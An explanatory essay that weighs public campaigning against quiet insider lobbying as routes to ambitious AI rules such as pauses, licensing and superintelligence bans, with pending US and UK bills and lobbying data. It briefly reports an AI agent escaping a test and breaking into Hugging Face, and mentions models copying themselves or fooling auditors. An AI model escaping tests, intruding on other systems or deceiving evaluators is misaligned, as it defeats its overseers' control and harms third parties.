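# Whether public advocacy for AI regulation helps or hurts the chances of ambitious government measures

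## What is the dispute about?

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at most intellectual work. Many AI researchers, and some of the people who run those companies, think such systems could escape human control. Many who share this worry want governments to regulate the most advanced AI strictly, up to and including a halt, but they disagree about how to persuade governments to do so. One camp wants to campaign among the public, because it doubts that politicians will impose costly rules on a rich industry unless voters push them. The other camp thinks lawmakers and officials already take the danger seriously, or will once someone explains it to them. It believes working with them quietly achieves more, and that public campaigns may undermine that work.

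The two camps want much the same laws but disagree about how voters form opinions, what persuades legislators, and how an industry responds when people attack it. These are factual questions, at least in principle, though the evidence is hard to get. The answers matter most to people with money or time to spend. For example, a foundation can pay for television advertisements or for policy staff in Washington, and if the advertisements do harm, funding them is worse than spending nothing.

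### The range of measures

People use "AI regulation" for anything from a reporting form to a worldwide prohibition. In rising order of ambition, the main proposals are these:

1. Transparency rules make developers publish how they assess the dangers of their models and what they do about them.
2. Incident reporting makes developers tell the government when something goes wrong, for example when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers.
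3. Mandatory testing makes developers check a model for dangerous abilities before release. Much depends on what follows a bad result. A regulator that can only publish it has far less power than one that can block the release.
4. Licensing turns the default around, so that nobody may build or release an advanced system without a permit.
5. A conditional pause lets development run until a model reaches a set level of danger, then stops it until the developer can show that the risk is under control. One version from 2023 would test whether a model could copy itself and keep running unaided, and would call a halt once it could reliably manage, say, 80% of the steps involved.
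6. An unconditional pause stops work on all models above a certain size or ability, whatever the tests show.
7. A ban on superintelligence forbids, with no end date, AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Transparency, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers are modest measures: companies can carry on developing. Ambitious measures are binding rules that could delay or stop the most advanced development, and the line between the two runs through the middle of mandatory testing. Testing with a power to block release is ambitious, as are licences, pauses and bans. (The ranking is rough. A ban on superintelligence might not touch a company for years, if its models fall short of the definition, while an unconditional pause would stop its work at once. The company may well fight the pause harder.)

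Evidence that campaigning helps or hurts one of these measures does not show that it does the same for the others. An incident-reporting rule requires some paperwork from a company, which may even welcome the rule. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert interviewed for Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), already sees support in both parties for safety requirements, perhaps including independent testing and transparency reports. A few well-informed staffers might be enough to get such a rule through without public pressure. A pause would force the same company to give up its plans and, opponents say, hand an advantage to China. A lawmaker who backs one therefore has to resist a great deal of lobbying, which may be impossible without public pressure.

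Slogans also affect which measures the public demands. "Pause AI" fits on a placard, but a rule that halts training when a model passes a given share of a set of tests does not. Campaigns therefore tend to favour simple requests, and a person who wants a conditional pause may end up with public demand for an unconditional one. An approach's success with one measure is also weak evidence that it would work for another. Private lobbying might win a transparency law but fail to win a ban, which the same companies would spend far more money fighting.

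### Public advocacy, briefing campaigns and insider work

Public advocacy, which some writers call the "outside game", is campaigning aimed at the general public to put pressure on governments. One example is *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, a script for constituents from 5 Calls, an American non-profit that helps people phone their representatives. The caller gives a name and a postcode and picks one to three requests from a list, such as supporting a bill to ban superintelligence or creating a dedicated AI committee in Congress. Callers who reach voicemail leave their full street address so that the office will count the call. The caller doesn't need to know anything about AI, because the call carries weight as coming from a voter in the representative's constituency.

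In a briefing campaign, advocates systematically meet lawmakers one at a time and ask each for a public commitment. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, runs one in the British Parliament. Its staff explain the risk to members and ask them to sign a public statement.

Insider work, or the "inside game", is private advice, memos and drafting for officials, advisers and institutions. In November 2026 a group of US representatives founded the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It will bring in developers, technical experts and officials to brief members and their staff after serious AI incidents, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Representative George Whitesides, 2026). An engineer who explains a break-in to congressional staff and later marks up their draft bill is doing insider work, and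 voters may never hear of it.

Organisations often cross these lines. ControlAI itself drafted the bill now before Parliament, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, and drafting legislation is insider work. The practical argument is therefore usually about where to spend additional money and time.

### Four questions

Arguments over whether advocacy "works" tend to run four questions together.

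The dispute is partly about whether advocacy changes public opinion. An advertisement can reach millions of people without changing their minds. Researchers can measure opinion by support, which is the share of people who favour a policy when a pollster asks, or by salience, which is how much the issue matters to people unprompted and how far it affects their vote. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91% of Americans said the country should set safety guardrails for AI. A campaign can hardly raise that figure, but it might raise salience or turn support for guardrails in general into support for a particular law.

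One question is whether public opinion changes policy. Large majorities can want something for years and not get it. Cappelletti (2026) observed in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Congress had done little to rein in the AI industry by September 2026. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative, blames the industry's money: "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it." If he is right, public opinion may have no effect. A campaigner would conclude instead that only angry voters can overcome donors' influence.

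Is the resulting policy the one its advocates wanted? Voters who demand regulation do not write the clauses. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill with sponsors from both parties, deals with transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would also bar the states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A successful campaign for federal rules could thus have helped to block stricter state ones. (Lori Trahan, one of the two sponsors, has since outlined a version that would keep the more protective state laws, but by late November she had not published its text.)

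The dispute is also about whether campaigns are a good use of money. A campaign can pass every other test and still be a poor use of it, because the law would have passed anyway or because the same sum would have achieved more in another form. The relevant measure is the campaign's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had got out of a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later two congressmen introduced a bill to let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. Anyone who credits a campaign with the bill has to explain why the break-in alone would not have produced it.

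People often reach the same verdict for different reasons. One critic of public campaigns thinks they don't persuade voters, while another thinks they persuade voters very well and fears the law that will result.

### How the argument began in 2023

Losing control of AI was a specialist concern until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most people who worked on the problem did research, took jobs at AI companies or advised officials, and many were wary of publicity. Within a few months, it became a public issue. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and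 nuclear war. The protest group PauseAI also formed that spring. A mass campaign was now possible, and the people who had worried about AI longest had to decide whether they wanted one.

In September the EA Forum held a debate week on pausing AI. The forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to spend money and careers and that had paid for much of the early work on AI safety. Contributors argued about the pause itself, including whether it should be conditional, and about tactics. Hardly anyone objected to persuading policymakers and AI researchers directly, but contributors disagreed about rousing the public. Holly Elmore, who went on to lead PauseAI's American branch, argued for it. Critics answered that the public would ask for something cruder than a conditional pause, that companies would put their effort into looking safe, and that a subject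 on which governments might have acted quietly would become a partisan fight. Hardly anyone had yet tried a mass campaign about AI, so both sides were largely guessing, using analogies with environmentalism and other older movements.

### What is pending in December 2026

Three years later, lawmakers in Washington and London have ambitious measures in front of them and have passed none of these.

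The furthest-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and halt development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, Cappelletti reported, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, which amounts to licensing. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching humans is a much lower bar than greatly outperforming them, so the ban could cover systems well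 short of what most people mean by superintelligence.

The idea is gaining ground among rising progressives, according to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026). But as of 2 December, the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders plans to reintroduce this one in January.

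Britain has a counterpart in ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced in September 2026. It would make it a crime to develop AI that could seriously damage national security by overriding or disabling the human authorities in charge. It would also curb precursors to such systems and oblige the government to seek a global ban. But it is a private member's bill, which a backbencher introduces without government backing, and Pinsent Masons points out that such bills very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. His government replied that a ban is not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). In October, ministers were still struggling to agree how far any AI rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the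 world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) followed the Hugging Face break-in and is narrower than the Sanders bill. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, explains as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, and it covers an operator that offers such a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident and could pay up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

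However, the bill does not cover incidents inside a structured test or systems that a company has not offered to outsiders. The July break-in that prompted the bill began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it. The bill is also hard to classify as ambitious or modest. The reporting duty is modest. The shutdown power is an ambitious kind of measure, but it applies to systems already in use and does not cover the training of new ones. In late November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wants it passed in the "lame duck" session, the last weeks before the new Congress.

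Other lawmakers want to change how Congress handles AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed a joint committee of both chambers, modeled on the 1946 Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In the same interview, reported on 7 December in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026), she called for the first time for an immediate pause on the most advanced models. Slotkin (2026) wants the committee to have "full power to pass laws" and to oversee the industry, whereas most joint committees can do little more than study a subject. Senator Ben Ray Luján had made a competing proposal in September, for a select committee of the Senate alone (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). A letter of 19 November from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) suggested a similar panel and asked the next Democratic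 leader to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes itself more capable without people in charge.

The new House AI safety caucus has already formed, but it is an informal group and cannot pass legislation. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Co-chair George Whitesides rejects the choice between doing nothing and banning AI, and wants "targeted" solutions. That suggests the caucus favors modest measures, but its founding members also include Casar, who co-wrote the superintelligence ban.

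Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and, from January 2027, will decide which bills get a vote and which executives have to testify. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and by Hickenlooper's count Democrats could hold 56 seats at most, so an ambitious federal law will need Republican votes there. President Trump, whose executive order of June 2026 relied on voluntary cooperation from AI companies, can also veto it until he leaves office in January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require many Republican votes in both.

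## Why might strong AI rules need public pressure?

Advocates of public campaigns blame the lack of ambitious AI laws on who gains and who loses from strong rules. If they are right, explaining the danger of AI more clearly to politicians will not be enough, because even those who understand it have little to gain by acting.

### Who pays and who benefits

A hypothetical licensing law might delay one company's next model by six months and cost it $2 billion in sales. The company could spend $20 million fighting the law and consider the money well spent. The same law might be worth $20 to each of 250 million adults because it makes a disaster slightly less likely. Those benefits would total $5 billion, well over the cost, but hardly anyone will read a bill or call a representative over $20, so lawmakers would hear far more often from the company than from voters.

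The economists George Stigler and Sam Peltzman used this sort of imbalance to explain why regulation often benefits the firms it covers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies their reasoning to large technology companies and adds that complexity helps them further. Detailed rules require expertise, and the US government is short of people who understand AI, so a regulator may have to rely on the industry for much of its information.

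Each voter gains little by campaigning for AI rules, even when the feared outcome is human extinction. Someone who ignores the issue gets the same protection as someone who campaigns every weekend, and one more letter barely changes the odds of a law passing. Voters also can never identify the people a law saved, whereas a company can estimate the sales it lost.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the same economics to argue against a central AI regulator, on the grounds that the regulated firms would shape its rules. Voters might force Congress to set up a licensing agency and then lose interest, while the companies lobby the agency for decades. Advocates who accept the economics therefore need public pressure to last long after Congress votes.

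### What a lawmaker stands to lose

The protest group PauseAI argued for public pressure in a 2026 fundraising appeal, which imagines a Member of the European Parliament who gets an excellent briefing on AI risk, believes most of it and does nothing. To act, she would have to use political capital and oppose an industry whose investment her own government is seeking. Her constituents write to her about other things. She would also be taking a position before her colleagues, so she alone would look foolish if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. If she kept quiet and disaster followed, she would share the blame with nearly everyone else.

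PauseAI's chief executive, who used to work in finance, compares the MEP to a fund manager. Clients forgive a manager who loses money when the whole market falls, but they leave one who loses money when others don't, even if that manager made the better bet. Letters from voters would show the MEP that some of the people who elect her will remember what she did, and give her something to point to when colleagues ask why she is bothering, though they would not improve the case for regulation itself.

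PauseAI says it met a real example in February 2026, at a conference it held in the European Parliament. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green MEP, agreed with its position but wanted more public support. In its summary, PauseAI says an MEP could not act without public backing, but in its fuller account Bricmont only asked for more of it. A politician can ask for help with something she would do anyway, and she may find it kinder to tell campaigners that they need more supporters than that she has other priorities.

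Another MEP at the conference, Brando Benifei, who co-led Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, did not wait for a public movement. He suggested that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI include conditional restrictions on development beyond set levels of capability, though a suggestion carries much less political risk than a vote. A single conversation, reported by a group that was raising money to build such a movement, is weak evidence either way. The signatures that briefing campaigns have collected from lawmakers are better evidence.

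### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers firmer support in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, which studies the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. These takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers, can bring layoffs and upend bargains between managers and workers, but the public rarely pays attention to the rules. Parties and legislatures largely left the subject alone, and business leaders got the outcomes they favoured. A review of the book, *Quiet politics* (2011), explains that the four countries ended up with different rules because their business leaders wanted different things.

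Businesses win fights over regulation with forms of influence that work best out of public view. Officials defer to their expertise and appoint them to the committees that write the rules, and journalists rely on them for quotes. They also have "structural power", which the Blavatnik School of Government's profile of the scholar Pepper Culpepper describes as influence through the investment decisions that politicians expect them to make. For example, a minister who fears that a company will build its next data centre abroad may drop a rule without being lobbied.

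Business has less influence over policy when many voters care about an issue for a sustained period, because parties can then win or lose votes on it. Culpepper (2010) found that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." On this theory, majority support for AI regulation in polls does little by itself, but a much smaller number of voters might have a large effect if they would switch parties over it.

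The 2023 fight over the EU's AI Act involved a lot of quiet politics. Meta sent member states a 134-page table showing the competing official drafts side by side, with its own preferred wording in the last column. Microsoft asked for references to independent experts to be removed from the requirements on large models. These details come from documents that a campaign group obtained from the Swedish government and published alongside Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Few voters could have followed a dispute this detailed, and civil society groups had too few staff to match the companies' lobbying.

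In March 2023, Benifei and his fellow negotiator proposed classifying systems such as ChatGPT as "high-risk", which would have brought strict duties. MEPs registered 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month of the year. By June, Parliament had settled on lighter duties for such models. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change to lobbying, and the timing fits, but some conservative MEPs had thought from the start that the proposal would cover harmless uses. Public attention to ChatGPT had already made general-purpose AI a higher priority for Parliament. Attention and lobbying seem to have pushed in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, but one episode is not enough to separate their effects.

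However, public attention only removes an advantage that businesses have, and they can still win without it. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, which looks back on the theory a decade later, Culpepper (2021) described Swiss referendums in which united business groups lost on immigration and executive pay but won on an inheritance tax, which they presented as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. He also stressed that the public has a limited attention span and can discipline governments on only a few issues at a time. AI has to compete with housing and inflation for that attention.

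Public attention also has to reach the rule in question. Americans' complaints about AI include lost jobs, rising electricity bills, loneliness and threats to human survival. Voters furious about data centres might get cheaper power while the clause defining a "loss-of-control scenario" stays as obscure as takeover law. Campaigners for ambitious measures would have to get voters to ask about that clause, or at least about the danger behind it.

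*American Business and Political Power*, an older study by Mark Smith, suggests a smaller role for advocates. It analysed lawmaking in the United States after the Second World War and found that business loses legislative battles unless it has public backing. The issues that unite companies, such as tax rates and air pollution, also draw the most media coverage, so citizens hear the arguments and take sides. If AI works the same way, a serious attempt at a pause would get prominent news coverage even without organised protests. Smaller and more technical measures would still get little public attention.

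### The case for an outside game

Holly Elmore applied this reasoning to AI in the EA Forum's September 2023 debate. She argued that people worried about AI had been using only half of the available methods, because most of the public would have dismissed the danger as science fiction. Once ChatGPT had made the public willing to listen, she thought, an extra hour of campaigning would achieve more than an extra hour of insider work, because campaigning had been neglected.

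She expected public support to help insiders. Politicians facing industry lobbyists could point to their voters, so advocates would have to concede less in negotiations. Companies that wanted to reassure a suspicious public would have a reason to let outside testers examine their models, and the testers would worry less about losing access if they published something unflattering. A loud demand for a pause would also make licensing seem moderate. Her example was animal welfare, where The Humane League both negotiates with food companies and protests against them. Companies agree to better standards partly to avoid worse publicity.

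Elmore expected campaigns to communicate what voters want, and legislators and experts to turn it into legislation. She also argued that if advocates stayed quiet, the public would still hear the AI companies' side. She worried that insiders who depend on those companies for salaries or access would come to share their views. She acknowledged that advocacy carries risks, above all that AI would become a partisan issue, and these risks are part of the case that advocacy backfires.

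Her argument from neglect is weaker than it was in 2023, when almost nobody was campaigning. ControlAI alone now has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people. But the campaigners are still tiny compared with the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million lobbying the US government between July and September 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That is more than twelve times what PauseAI says it had spent worldwide since its founding in 2023.

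PauseAI's own case in 2026 was more specific about what a movement is for. It listed five conditions for an international pause:

1. a public mandate that makes signing a treaty politically rewarding
2. agreement among experts and other elites that a pause is the responsible course
3. political will in several major powers
4. a worked-out technical plan for enforcing it
5. the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action

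PauseAI thinks a movement can supply the mandate, the will and the capacity to react, and it leaves expert agreement and technical plans mostly to others. It argues that the movement has to be organised before a crisis, because the opportunity would pass while people were still setting up mailing lists. It also says mass letters do not need to be well argued, because politicians mostly count them as a sign of how many voters care enough to write.

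The difficulty is getting enough people involved. PauseAI has national groups in more than fifteen countries, and in February 2026 it helped to organise what it calls the largest AI safety protest so far, a march of about 300 people through London. A British MP typically represents some 70,000 voters and could ignore 300 people spread across a capital city. PauseAI argues in response that worry about AI is already common but unorganised, and that organisers who train other organisers can grow a movement quickly. It is over 80% confident that ten times the money would build a large, effective movement within two years, though nothing it has done so far comes close to testing that estimate.

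### Who gets the meetings

Advocates often cite counts of meetings to support the claim that industry drowns out other voices. The best-known British figure is more than 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry. It comes from a 2026 assessment of ControlAI's work by lgonza, a member of the volunteer group Torchbearer Community, and a co-author. They used the British government's published records from October 2024 to December 2025 to count meetings about AI with companies and other pro-AI organisations. They found 314 at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), where there were 8.7 industry voices for each non-industry voice. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister across all departments.

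Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The two writers declare this conflict of interest. Their count is still consistent with a more independent one. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) found that recorded AI lobbying contacts with British and Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament rose from 42 in 2022 to almost 500 in 2025. Both counts are probably too low, because ministers don't have to report WhatsApp messages or impromptu calls, and their special advisers don't have to report any contact with lobbyists.

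Government records of ministers' meetings give the minister, the date, the visitor and a few words of explanation. On 6 January 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, met Anthropic, AMD and Microsoft about the government's plan to expand the use of AI (DSIT, 2025). That autumn his successor, Liz Kendall, met CoreWeave about infrastructure and Universal Music Group about AI and copyright (DSIT, 2026). None of these entries mentions safety rules. Record companies are businesses too, but they want tighter limits on what AI developers may copy.

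A large number of meetings therefore does not show that companies spent them arguing against strong rules. In Scottish records, which are slightly more detailed about content, Transparency International UK found that 63% of 103 meetings on AI since 2022 promoted wider use of AI or the infrastructure for it, and 9% discussed its risks. Companies may not need to attack regulation if ministers hear about AI almost entirely as a source of growth.

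Documents occasionally show how access turns into influence. Weeks after Labour took office in July 2024, Kyle met Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis agreed to act as a "sense check" on the government's AI work, including legislation and safety, according to papers obtained for Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*. The government was asking him to comment on rules that might bind his own company. DSIT said it made no apologies for regular contact with the sector. Hassabis's deep knowledge of AI is the kind of advantage that Culpepper describes.

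The main European figure also comes from a campaign group, Corporate Europe Observatory, which counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with an academic. MEPs, who face voters, were somewhat more balanced, holding 185 of their 277 meetings with industry. Civil society's seven-to-one disadvantage in Commission meetings did not prevent binding rules, since the EU passed the AI Act in 2024 with duties for the makers of general-purpose models. But none of those duties amounts to a pause, and Corporate Europe Observatory would say the lobbying weakened them.

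Industry still has the advantage in Brussels while the EU revises its digital rules. AFP's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) reports that technology, energy and chemical companies are spending more than ever on EU lobbying. In October 2026 Ireland, which was chairing the final negotiations, prepared an invitation-only AI summit in Dublin. *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (Liz Carolan, 2026) reported that at least three European commissioners would attend and that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had prominent speaking slots. Culpepper had already used Ireland as an example of structural power. The Irish economy depends on American technology firms, so any Irish government has to consider what they want, and the firms rely on the government to defend them in Brussels.

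Members of the public can comment on AI policy through government consultations. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia, which drew 326, 510 and 73 responses. Colombia's ministry published its final plan six days after comments closed, with the draft's structure and content intact. Australia set up a temporary expert group in response, but Aaronson and Moreno judged that none of the three governments made any real change to policy because of the comments. A few hundred comments are too few to test the effect of mass pressure, but these cases suggest that unorganised public opinion has little influence on policy.

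### Access can end at an election

Advocates of public pressure also argue that it lasts longer than an adviser's influence, which depends on particular ministers who can lose office or change their minds. Voters who care about AI remain when the government changes. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, but its successor in Paris in early 2025 was called an "AI Action Summit", and the US vice president, JD Vance, said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Jess Whittlestone lists changes of government among the possible reasons for the shift.

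The Conservative Environment Network, a group of environmentally minded British MPs, is another example. As lgonza points out, it spent well over a decade building a membership of more than 130 in Parliament and had 49 left after the 2024 election. But the Conservatives lost about two-thirds of their seats that year, so the network kept roughly the same share of a much smaller party. Its mistake was to recruit from only one party, and a briefing campaign that signs up members of every party would lose far less when power changes hands.

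AI companies also have to adapt when power changes hands in Washington. Ashley Gold (2026) reports in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that AI executives were warmly welcomed at the Trump White House but were bracing for a Democratic Congress. Voters elected one a month later. Companies can befriend whoever wins more easily than small advocacy groups can.

Public support for regulation also fades. Anger at the banks helped to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010. In 2018, when the anger had cooled, Congress exempted more banks from some of the law's requirements, including Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. Culpepper and the political scientist Taeku Lee discussed the law in an interview with Matt Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, and Culpepper expects most regulation that follows a scandal to erode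 in this way. A movement can slow the erosion if its organisations survive, but they depend on donors. PauseAI warned in mid-2026 that it would run out of money that October.

### Other counterweights to industry

Even if all of this is right, it shows only that strong rules need something to offset the industry's influence. Pressure from voters is one of several things that might do so.

Companies' political influence can be offset by that of other companies. Record labels and AI developers want opposite copyright laws, and POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight than others do. Governments can exploit such divisions. Culpepper cites an example from the political scientist Scott James: after the financial crisis, once the British government had made clear that it would impose tough reforms on the big banks, they stopped working together and each began fighting for its own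 exemptions. But the government committed to the reforms before the banks split, and it did so after a crisis that had enraged the public.

Quiet politics is a theory about public attention, which a determined individual or a disaster can attract as well as a campaign can. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, spent years fighting Facebook and other companies in the European courts. Senator Carl Levin used his power to demand documents from Goldman Sachs, then read out emails in which its staff disparaged the investments they were selling to clients. Culpepper told Grossmann that Republican resistance to Dodd-Frank collapsed within days. Levin's success depended on public outrage, but no protest group had to produce it.

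PauseAI concedes that governments agreed to past moratoriums, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency demanding them. It argues that AI is different because companies and states have much more to gain by continuing. That is plausible, since no trillion-dollar industry depended on human cloning. It also implies that the more money a rule would cost, the more public pressure it needs. Few of the other counterweights to the AI industry would help secure a pause. Record companies, for example, want payment for their songs and would probably settle for that.

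Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests that advocates could need less pressure if they took governments' priorities as given and designed safety policies that genuinely serve them. Governments that want growth might fund AI for vaccine development, which would also protect against pathogens designed with AI. Those worried about foreign threats might pay for experts who can track what new models can do, and any government has reason to prepare for an AI-assisted attack on its power grid. She also recommends trying to raise political interest, including among the public, and keeping bolder proposals ready for when governments want them.

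Campaigners can reply that all three of her examples are modest. A country could adopt all three while its companies kept building more powerful systems at full speed. Proposals that fit what governments already want will tend to leave out measures they don't want, which at present include stopping the development of more powerful systems.

The reply is a little too strong, because ambitious powers can sometimes serve goals that governments already have. lgonza describes an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill, proposed by British MPs from several parties in March 2026, that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI models in an emergency. The MPs presented it as a matter of national security, which the government already cares about, though proposing an amendment is a long way from passing one. In another example, from Elmore's own essay, American law requires federal agencies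 to assess the environmental effects of certain projects before they go ahead, which takes 3.4 years on average. A duty to write a report can evidently delay a project for longer than the six-month pause requested in the 2023 open letter.

A permanent ban on superintelligence is much harder to tie to a goal governments already have. They want advanced AI for growth and defence, and a ban would mean giving up some of both, so its supporters have to find backers who care about the danger itself.

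## Are lawmakers and officials already receptive?

Advocates of insider work think that officials would often agree to sensible rules on AI, but that hardly anyone those officials trust has explained the danger to them. If that is right, campaigning through voters is a slower and riskier way to persuade officials than contacting them directly.

### The case for working quietly

In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphael (2026) argues for this approach, drawing on two years of practising it. He co-founded CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, where about 70% of the work is private memos and letters, each meant for a single policymaker.

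He thinks two or three people in France's executive matter more for AI policy than the whole of parliament, and that a well-briefed adviser to a minister is far more useful than a well-briefed backbencher. A small organisation can get to know those few people, but it has little hope of reaching millions of voters.

At first, Charbel-Raphael arrived at meetings with urgent talking points and delivered them whatever the official wanted to discuss, a style he calls "the bazooka". This does limited damage in a parliament, where he can approach hundreds of other members. But the three or four relevant people in a government all know one another, so one bad meeting can hurt his chances with the others. He now begins by finding out what the official is working on that month and helping with it, perhaps with a short note or an introduction, even if the subject has nothing to do with catastrophe.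 Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to Charbel-Raphael's own concerns, and by then will trust his answer.

He also picks requests that officials can grant at little risk to themselves. The main point of a memo is often that a phrase is safe to use because another official document already contains it. A UNESCO working group's draft report on "red lines" for AI listed uses to forbid but left out dangerous behaviour by the systems themselves. CeSIA objected and wrote the missing section, which the working group added. CeSIA also worked on the questionnaire that the G7 countries send to leading AI companies, where it pressed for questions about whistleblower protection and about the point at which a model's risks become unacceptable, and neither change required a petition.

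Charbel-Raphael thinks campaigners who hold out for a moratorium neglect modest requests, such as transparency and mandatory incident reporting, that have a serious chance of passing now. The value of such measures depends partly on whether they fail independently. If audits, incident reports and pre-release tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time, so several modest measures together give good protection. But a system that can fool the auditors might fool the testers in the same way, and then three safeguards are hardly better than one. He suspects that this explains part of the disagreement between insiders, who expect the safeguards to add up, and outsiders, who expect them to fail together and therefore want something more drastic.

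### Which officials matter depends on the country

French MPs have little say over AI because the main law, the AI Act, comes from the EU. The president's office sets the country's long-term direction. The prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what the French AI safety institute does and what France puts on the G7 agenda. People often ask Charbel-Raphael whether CeSIA should brief parliamentarians as ControlAI does, and he leans towards no. If CeSIA had three times the staff, he would assign a third of them to these briefings, since friendly MPs are useful for open letters, committee questions and political cover.

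He thinks ControlAI's choice makes sense in Britain. The prime minister comes from Parliament and depends on its support, so backbenchers can force the government to act, and an MP who attends a briefing this year may be a minister next year.

International bodies resemble France, because the world has no parliament to lobby and government delegates run the G7, the OECD and most of the UN. Even where a legislature has passed a law, officials decide how strictly to enforce it. The European Commission, for example, will decide whether anyone is fined under the AI Act, and the Act doesn't cover military systems.

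The United States fits neither pattern well. Only Congress can create a licensing system that outlasts a president, but the executive can do a good deal on its own. Charbel-Raphael says he has no experience there. His one example of a productive legislator is Scott Wiener, who steered the transparency law SB 53 through California's legislature. He considers the current administration hostile to AI governance at the UN, and says that if it stays that way through 2028, much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait. Private access to the White House would be extremely valuable, but few people who want ambitious measures have it.

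In an early draft of his essay, he claimed that the general public has no power. He has since withdrawn this, but still thinks it has little. He now says that child safety dominates the AI agenda in several countries mostly because voters care about it, and that local anger about data centres can undo $200 million of industry spending on American elections. He also shows political advisers a poll commissioned by CeSIA, in which French supporters of red lines for AI outnumbered opponents nine to one, as proof that they can back the idea safely.

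This concession matters more than he acknowledges. If officials grant requests that carry no political risk, public opinion helps determine which requests are politically safe. When a colleague suggested that outside pressure had created the conditions for insiders to succeed, he partly agreed, saying that press coverage of AI risk had made many officials easier to reach.

### Who checks the insiders?

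*The invisible side of AI governance* opens with a list of achievements that Charbel-Raphael attributes to invisible work, including the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models and the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. He doesn't know who was responsible for many of them, and says CeSIA had no part in most. In the comments, a critic who works in the same French circles doubted even the successes that Charbel-Raphael partly credited to CeSIA.

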